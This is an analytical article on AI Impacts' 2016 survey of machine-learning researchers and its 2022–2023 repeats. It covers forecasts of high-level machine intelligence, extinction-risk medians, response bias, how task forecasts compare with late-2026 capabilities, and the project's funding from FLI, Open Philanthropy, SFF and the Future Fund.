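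### Risk and safety research

Respondents assigned probabilities, totaling 100 percent, to five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence on humanity. The median probabilities were 20 percent for extremely good, 25 percent for good, 20 percent for neutral, 10 percent for bad and 5 percent for extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The medians add up to 80 percent rather than 100 because each was calculated separately.

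Grace found it especially notable that a group of scientists would give a project they know well a 5 percent chance of leading to outcomes near extinction. She added that the figure might turn out to be "misuse of small probabilities". People do tend to use 5 percent as a generic small number, and the survey cannot distinguish respondents who considered the figure carefully from those who gave it out of politeness.

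She also saw "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments, but that overstates the survey's results. Respondents read a passage by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who argues that a capable system with slightly wrong goals will pursue them at the expense of what people care about. Grace and colleagues report that 70 percent thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but only 5 percent put it among the most important in the field. 63 percent thought it less valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

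When asked about safety research in general, 48 percent of respondents wanted society to give it more priority and 12 percent wanted less. But AI Impacts defined such research broadly, so a researcher could favor it without worrying about extinction. The definition included making models easier to interpret, proving software correct and policy work on spreading the benefits of AI.

### Who answered, and whether they can forecast

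Four in five of the people contacted did not reply. If those with strong views were more likely to reply, the results would be skewed. To reduce this risk, Grace and colleagues did not mention the survey's content or goals in the invitation. They also compared respondents with a random sample of 399 people who hadn't replied, and called the differences small.

The people who didn't reply had an average of 4,528 citations, against 2,741 for respondents, and 11.1 years in the field, against 8.6. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The gaps probably did little to bias the HLMI forecast, since citations and seniority barely predicted people's answers. Region did predict them, but the two groups were similar in that respect, with 31 percent of respondents and 34 percent of the others educated in Asia. The comparison can't detect differences in opinion that are unrelated to these traits.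 It also counts 406 respondents, while the rest of the paper counts 352, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

A commentary reposted by Slate Star Codex Abridged (2017) praised the sample as a better cross-section of mainstream opinion than Müller and Bostrom's, which had included too many people from futurist conferences. Another possible objection is that machine learning is only one part of AI. A revised text of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* answered this by citing a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, whose nearly identical question produced median dates of 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, close to the 2016 survey's 2057. The revision also corrected a table that had mixed up the labels for truck drivers, surgeons and salespeople.

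Even a representative sample of researchers could forecast poorly. Grace and her co-authors acknowledged this, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts predicted less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation. But they argued that progress in many technologies is regular over long periods even when single breakthroughs are not, that AI performance has shown similar trends, and that the average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than one person's forecast picked at random.

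The reply about regular trends is the weakest because it supports extrapolating from measurements, which the respondents were not obviously doing. People who read a date off a trend shouldn't move it by half a century when the question is worded differently. Averaging helps when errors point in different directions, but it can't remove an error that the wording produces in everyone. The best reply was that anyone could check many of the respondents' forecasts within a decade.

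### The task forecasts ten years on

Respondents forecast when 32 narrow tasks would become feasible for AI, though each person saw only four. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. On the averaged curves, 20 of the 32 had at least a 50 percent chance of being feasible within ten years. The table compares the forecasts for three tasks and one occupation with the situation in late 2026. The chances by 2026 are medians from the fixed-year version.

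| Forecast | 50 percent date | Median chance by 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | 50% | Achieved |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | 25% | Achieved |
| Choose and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | 5% | Proofs achieved; choice of theorems less clear |
| Do a surgeon's job | 2053 | 5% | Not achieved |

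The translation forecast was about right. Large language models could translate between most widely spoken languages to that modest standard by 2024. The essay forecast was a few years too late, since ChatGPT could write a good school essay when OpenAI released it in November 2022. But in the fixed-probability version of the question, the median answer was seven years, or 2023, which was very close.

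The mathematics forecast was off by decades. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had worked through about 4,000 problems, most of them from a single prompt. But the forecast task also required the machine to come up with the theorems, and OpenAI gave its model the problems.

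Respondents had also predicted that AI would take 34 years to succeed in the Putnam competition, an undergraduate contest whose problems have known solutions and are much easier than open problems of this kind.

The forecast date for surgery is still 27 years away, and respondents were right to think it unlikely by 2026. But they expected machines to do a surgeon's whole job before research mathematics, and machines did the mathematics first. This is more surprising because, as Grace pointed out, an occupation should normally be automated later than a narrow task that sounds similar. The paper's best-known chart puts occupations and tasks on one timeline, although their forecasts came from different sets of questions with different framing effects.

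Four forecasts are too few to judge the accuracy of all 32, and an event given a 5 percent chance sometimes happens. Still, the large error in mathematics was a forecast that was too late, which is a reason to doubt the survey's most distant dates, including 2138 for full automation. AI Impacts has since repeated the survey on a larger scale, most recently with the 2,778 researchers in Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

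### The funding credit

At the end of the paper, Grace and colleagues thank FHI, FLI and Open Philanthropy "for supporting this work". They don't name particular grants or amounts, or say which funder supported what.

The paper's thanks to FLI could refer to Grace's $49,310 grant, to a larger grant that her co-author Owain Evans had from the same round, or to both. Evans, a researcher at FHI, was recommended for $227,212 to develop algorithms that infer people's preferences from their imperfect behavior, as Kumar (2016) describes in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*. Evans (2020) dates the grant to 2015–2018 and names Andreas Stuhlmüller as his partner. The paper thanks Stuhlmüller for comments, along with Michael Webb, who also had a grant from the round. Salvatier worked on both projects and helped write the software for Evans's.

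FHI's support may also include FLI money. The round's largest grant went to a joint Oxford–Cambridge center, and two more went to FHI researchers, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*. Three of the paper's five authors, including Grace, list FHI as an affiliation. Open Philanthropy funded part of the same round, so the paper's thanks to Open Philanthropy could refer to that contribution or to separate support.

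Grace's grant is still the more likely source of whatever FLI money went into the survey. Kumar lists Evans's papers, an online textbook and two continuing projects, all on learning from human behavior or judgment, but does not mention the survey, although its data collection had ended three months earlier. FLI's profile of Grace presents the survey as the work of AI Impacts. FLI's list of publications from the round is slight evidence the other way, because it includes Evans's papers but neither the survey nor anything else by AI Impacts. However, that list stops at about the end of 2016, before the paper came out.

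The dates also fit Grace's grant, since most of the interviews, the design work and all the responses fell within the year for which FLI's money was meant to pay a part-time researcher. The comparison with people who hadn't replied used data from February 2017, after that year had ended, and the paper came out three months later. FLI could therefore have paid for some of the work on preparing and running the survey, but its grant probably didn't cover the later analysis and writing. Nobody has published an account of who paid the respondents.

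## Money, staff and further surveys since 2016

FLI's grant covered the year to the end of August 2016. For about three years afterward, AI Impacts received awards of similar size. The first, in December 2016, was for $32,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017). In June 2018 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $100,000 over two years, or $50,000 a year, almost the same as FLI's $49,310. Most of the money came later, between 2021 and 2023.

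### Later funding

The largest source of later money was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants for wealthy donors to pay. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the most frequent donor. MIRI receives the money on AI Impacts' behalf, as it did in 2015.

| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $32,000 |
| June 2018 | Open Philanthropy, for two years | $100,000 |
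| Late 2019 | SFF ($70,000) and Tallinn ($30,000) | $100,000 |
| First half of 2020 | SFF round | $60,000 |
| September 2020 | EA Funds | $75,000 |
| November 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $50,000 |
| First half of 2021 | SFF round: Tallinn ($221,000) and Jed McCaleb ($82,000) | $303,000 |
| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $364,893 |
| June 2022 | Future Fund, for a repeat of the 2016 survey (payment uncertain) | $250,000 |
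| Second half of 2022 | SFF round: Tallinn | $546,000 |
| August 2023 | Open Philanthropy, for an expert survey | $345,000 |
| August 2023 | Open Philanthropy, for two years | $620,000 |
| Second half of 2023 | SFF round: Tallinn ($179,000) and FLI ($162,000) | $341,000 |
| 2026 | SFF round: Dustin Moskovitz ($239,000) and Tallinn ($112,000) | $351,000 |

The six grants in Open Philanthropy's database total $1,511,893, about 31 times the 2015 grant from FLI. The SFF rounds total about $1.7 million. Across the whole table, AI Impacts won roughly $3.5 million after the FLI grant, 70 percent of it in 2022 and 2023. That is a minimum, because AI Impacts also lists the Centre for Effective Altruism, the company Fathom Computing and unnamed private donors as supporters without giving amounts.

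Most of these figures come from the funders. The 2020 SFF figure and the August 2023 dates come from two entries in Longterm Wiki's grants database, *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *General Support of AI Impacts*. The 2020 figure is probably right, because the three SFF rounds up to July 2022 total $463,000, and the EA Forum wiki page *AI Impacts (Organisation)* puts SFF's support by then at "over $450,000".

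AI Impacts also rose among grantees by award size, from the fourth smallest of 37 in FLI's 2015 round to the fourth largest of 28 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022).

FLI gave to AI Impacts again in 2023. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement of its second round that year (2023), $162,000 of the project's award came from FLI, more than three times what FLI had recommended in 2015. AI Impacts was one of only four organizations listed with FLI money in that round. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants* also lists the project, for general support. The two awards total $211,310 over eight years, but the second played no part in the early research or the 2016 survey.

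### How the funders chose

SFF asks a handful of evaluators, called recommenders, to state how valuable additional money would be to each applicant. A program then allocates money on behalf of each evaluator in turn, and the donors decide how much weight each evaluator gets. SFF says it designed the system to favor projects that excite at least one evaluator, rather than all of them, so a large award doesn't necessarily mean that the evaluators generally approved of the project.

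The ties between funders and grantees seen in the 2015 round continued. Grace is named as a recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), for the round that awarded AI Impacts $303,000. SFF did not say in the announcement whether she stood aside from that decision. In EA Funds' *September 2020* (2020), the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund welcomed Asya Bergal, a researcher at AI Impacts, as a new colleague. The EA Forum page cites the same report for the fund's $75,000 grant to AI Impacts.

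The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) list no awards to AI Impacts, although two of MIRI's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were among the 2025 recommenders. SFF publishes only its awards, so AI Impacts may not have applied in those years.

Open Philanthropy names Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra as the investigators of its November 2020 grant to AI Impacts. Both have written long reports on AI timelines, which AI Impacts also studies. They were well placed to judge the work, though people who study a subject professionally are also likely to think it deserves funding.

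Most of the money originally came from Moskovitz and Tallinn. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of Open Philanthropy's funds. Open Philanthropy's six grants, Moskovitz's share of the 2026 award and Tallinn's contributions through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) make up about four-fifths of the table's total. The 2026 award, which is on SFF's list of recommendations, is the only new award to AI Impacts in the main funders' lists since 2023.

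### The Future Fund's $250,000

The total is uncertain mainly because of the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In June 2022 the fund announced $250,000 for "rerunning the highly-cited survey" of 2016 and for analyzing and publishing the results. FTX collapsed that November. The fund's staff resigned, some grantees never received the money they were promised, and the bankruptcy estate later tried to recover money from others.

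It is unclear whether AI Impacts received the money, or kept it if it did. The EA Forum page lists the $250,000 as received by July 2022, but it relies on the Future Fund's list of grants, which is evidence only that the fund promised the money. AI Impacts leaves the Future Fund out of its list of current and past supporters, which would make sense if the money never arrived or was returned. But the omission is weak evidence, because the list also mentions "other private donors", who could include the Future Fund.

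It is also unclear which of two grants paid for the 2022 survey, since either could have. The Future Fund offered money specifically for the survey in the month it began. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support* records a grant of $364,893 that same month, which AI Impacts could spend as it liked.

### Staff

In 2015, AI Impacts had enough money from FLI and FHI combined for one part-time researcher. It grew from two to seven full-time staff in 2022, its best-funded year up to then. The awards announced that year come to about $166,000 for each of the seven, if all the money arrived, though AI Impacts could spread general support over several years.

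The growth didn't last. AI Impacts listed four staff members in October 2023, and by November 2026 Grace was the only researcher it listed.

The funding history doesn't explain the decline in staff. AI Impacts said that it was not fully funded through 2023, and that further donations would help it hire researchers and run a summer internship program. But it was awarded about $1.3 million in 2023, more than in any other year, and its staff was already smaller by that October. The staff shrank further during a later gap in SFF awards, but the timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other. The 2026 award is about seven times FLI's 2015 grant, so it could pay for more than the present staff.

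### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

The clearest result of the later funding is two repeats of the 2016 survey. AI Impacts asked many more people the same central questions, so the answers can be compared over time.

*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (Stein-Perlman, Weinstein-Raun and Grace, 2022) reports a survey, run from June to August 2022, that again went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) or ICML, this time in 2021. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues widened the group to researchers who had published at any of five conferences or in one journal, and collected answers in October. The results appeared as a preprint in January 2024 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025.

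| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers contacted | 1,634 | about 4,270 | about 18,500 |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | about 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Open Philanthropy made its $345,000 survey grant two months before the 2023 survey began and revised the amount in March 2024. Grace and her co-authors offered each participant $50. If all 2,778 accepted, the payments came to about $139,000, which is 40 percent of Open Philanthropy's grant and nearly three times FLI's whole grant for 2015–16.

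The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed from 2016 to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, which may explain some of the shift, but a more likely cause is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. Most forecasts for individual tasks also moved earlier, though usually by much less.

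Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027. As in the earlier surveys, they were asked to assume that no major disruption would hold science back.

A much larger sample did not close the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and for full automation of labor, which was 77 years in 2016, about 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. The choice of question therefore changes the forecast about five times as much as the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. That shift is still informative, because AI Impacts used the same wording in both years and both forecasts moved in the same direction. A reader can reasonably conclude that researchers expected both milestones sooner in 2023, while putting little trust in the specific year 2047.

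The answers about risk changed less. In all three surveys the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked about extinction in several other ways, and between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Still, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though many of them allowed some chance of catastrophe.

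The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 48 percent in 2016 to about 70 percent in 2023. Despite concern about risk, the researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress in AI would be better for humanity.

### The charge of exaggeration

Within weeks of the preprint, *Scientific American* ran Chris Stokel-Walker's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024). Critics in the article objected to the framing of the questions and to AI Impacts' links with funders who worry about existential risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined to take part in the survey because he thought many questions were written from the perspective of people who fear an existential catastrophe.

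Dietterich's refusal illustrates a weakness in the survey, which will overstate researchers' worry if skeptics leave after seeing the questions and worried researchers stay. About 85 percent of the researchers contacted in 2023 didn't respond, so this effect could have been large. Offering $50 should have reduced the problem by giving people without strong opinions a reason to finish, but it was unlikely to persuade someone who objected to the questions on principle.

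Grace published replies on participation bias and on funding in October 2025. The survey's numbers limit how much participation bias can explain. Even if every researcher who didn't respond would have put the chance of an extinction-level outcome below 10 percent, those who put it at 10 percent or more would still make up 6 to 8 percent of everyone contacted, compared with 38 to 51 percent of respondents in the published results. The true share is almost certainly above this minimum, because it is hard to believe that none of the 85 percent who didn't respond shared the concern.

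The complaint about funding is right on the facts, since Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and FLI all regard advanced AI as a possible catastrophe and together supplied most of AI Impacts' money. But the funders didn't answer the survey questions, and the median was 5 percent both in 2016, when the project was tiny, and in 2023, when it had a dedicated survey grant. If the funders' money had pushed the results toward alarm, the median would probably have risen with the budget.

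Funders could have more influence over which questions a survey includes. A group with other interests might have spent less time on extinction and more on, say, employment. The 2023 survey also covered nearer-term problems, and more than half the respondents saw reason for substantial or extreme concern about several of them, including misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality. Newspapers still reported mostly on extinction. The charge of exaggeration is therefore strongest against accounts that present the 5 percent as a measured risk. It is weaker against the survey, because the survey measured opinions and AI Impacts publishes its questions, so people can check them for loaded wording.

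### How Open Philanthropy judged the 2015 round

Open Philanthropy reviewed the 2015 round about a year and a half after the awards, too early to consider the 2016 survey's publication. It counted 43 papers and 87 workshops from the round's projects, but was uncertain how much of this would have happened without the grants, because researchers often had other funding and many would have worked on related subjects anyway.

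The count is also a poor measure of AI Impacts. Forty-three papers across 37 projects is little more than one each, and the count leaves out web pages and blog posts, which were most of what AI Impacts published.

The funders' later decisions are better evidence of what they thought of the project. Open Philanthropy made its first direct grant to AI Impacts in December 2016, at about the time it was reviewing the 2015 round, and later made five more. FLI funded the project again after eight years. Neither published a detailed assessment of the early research with its later grants, and an organization can fund a project for its prospects as much as for its past work. Still, both donors to the 2015 round gave AI Impacts a larger grant after seeing what it did with a small one.
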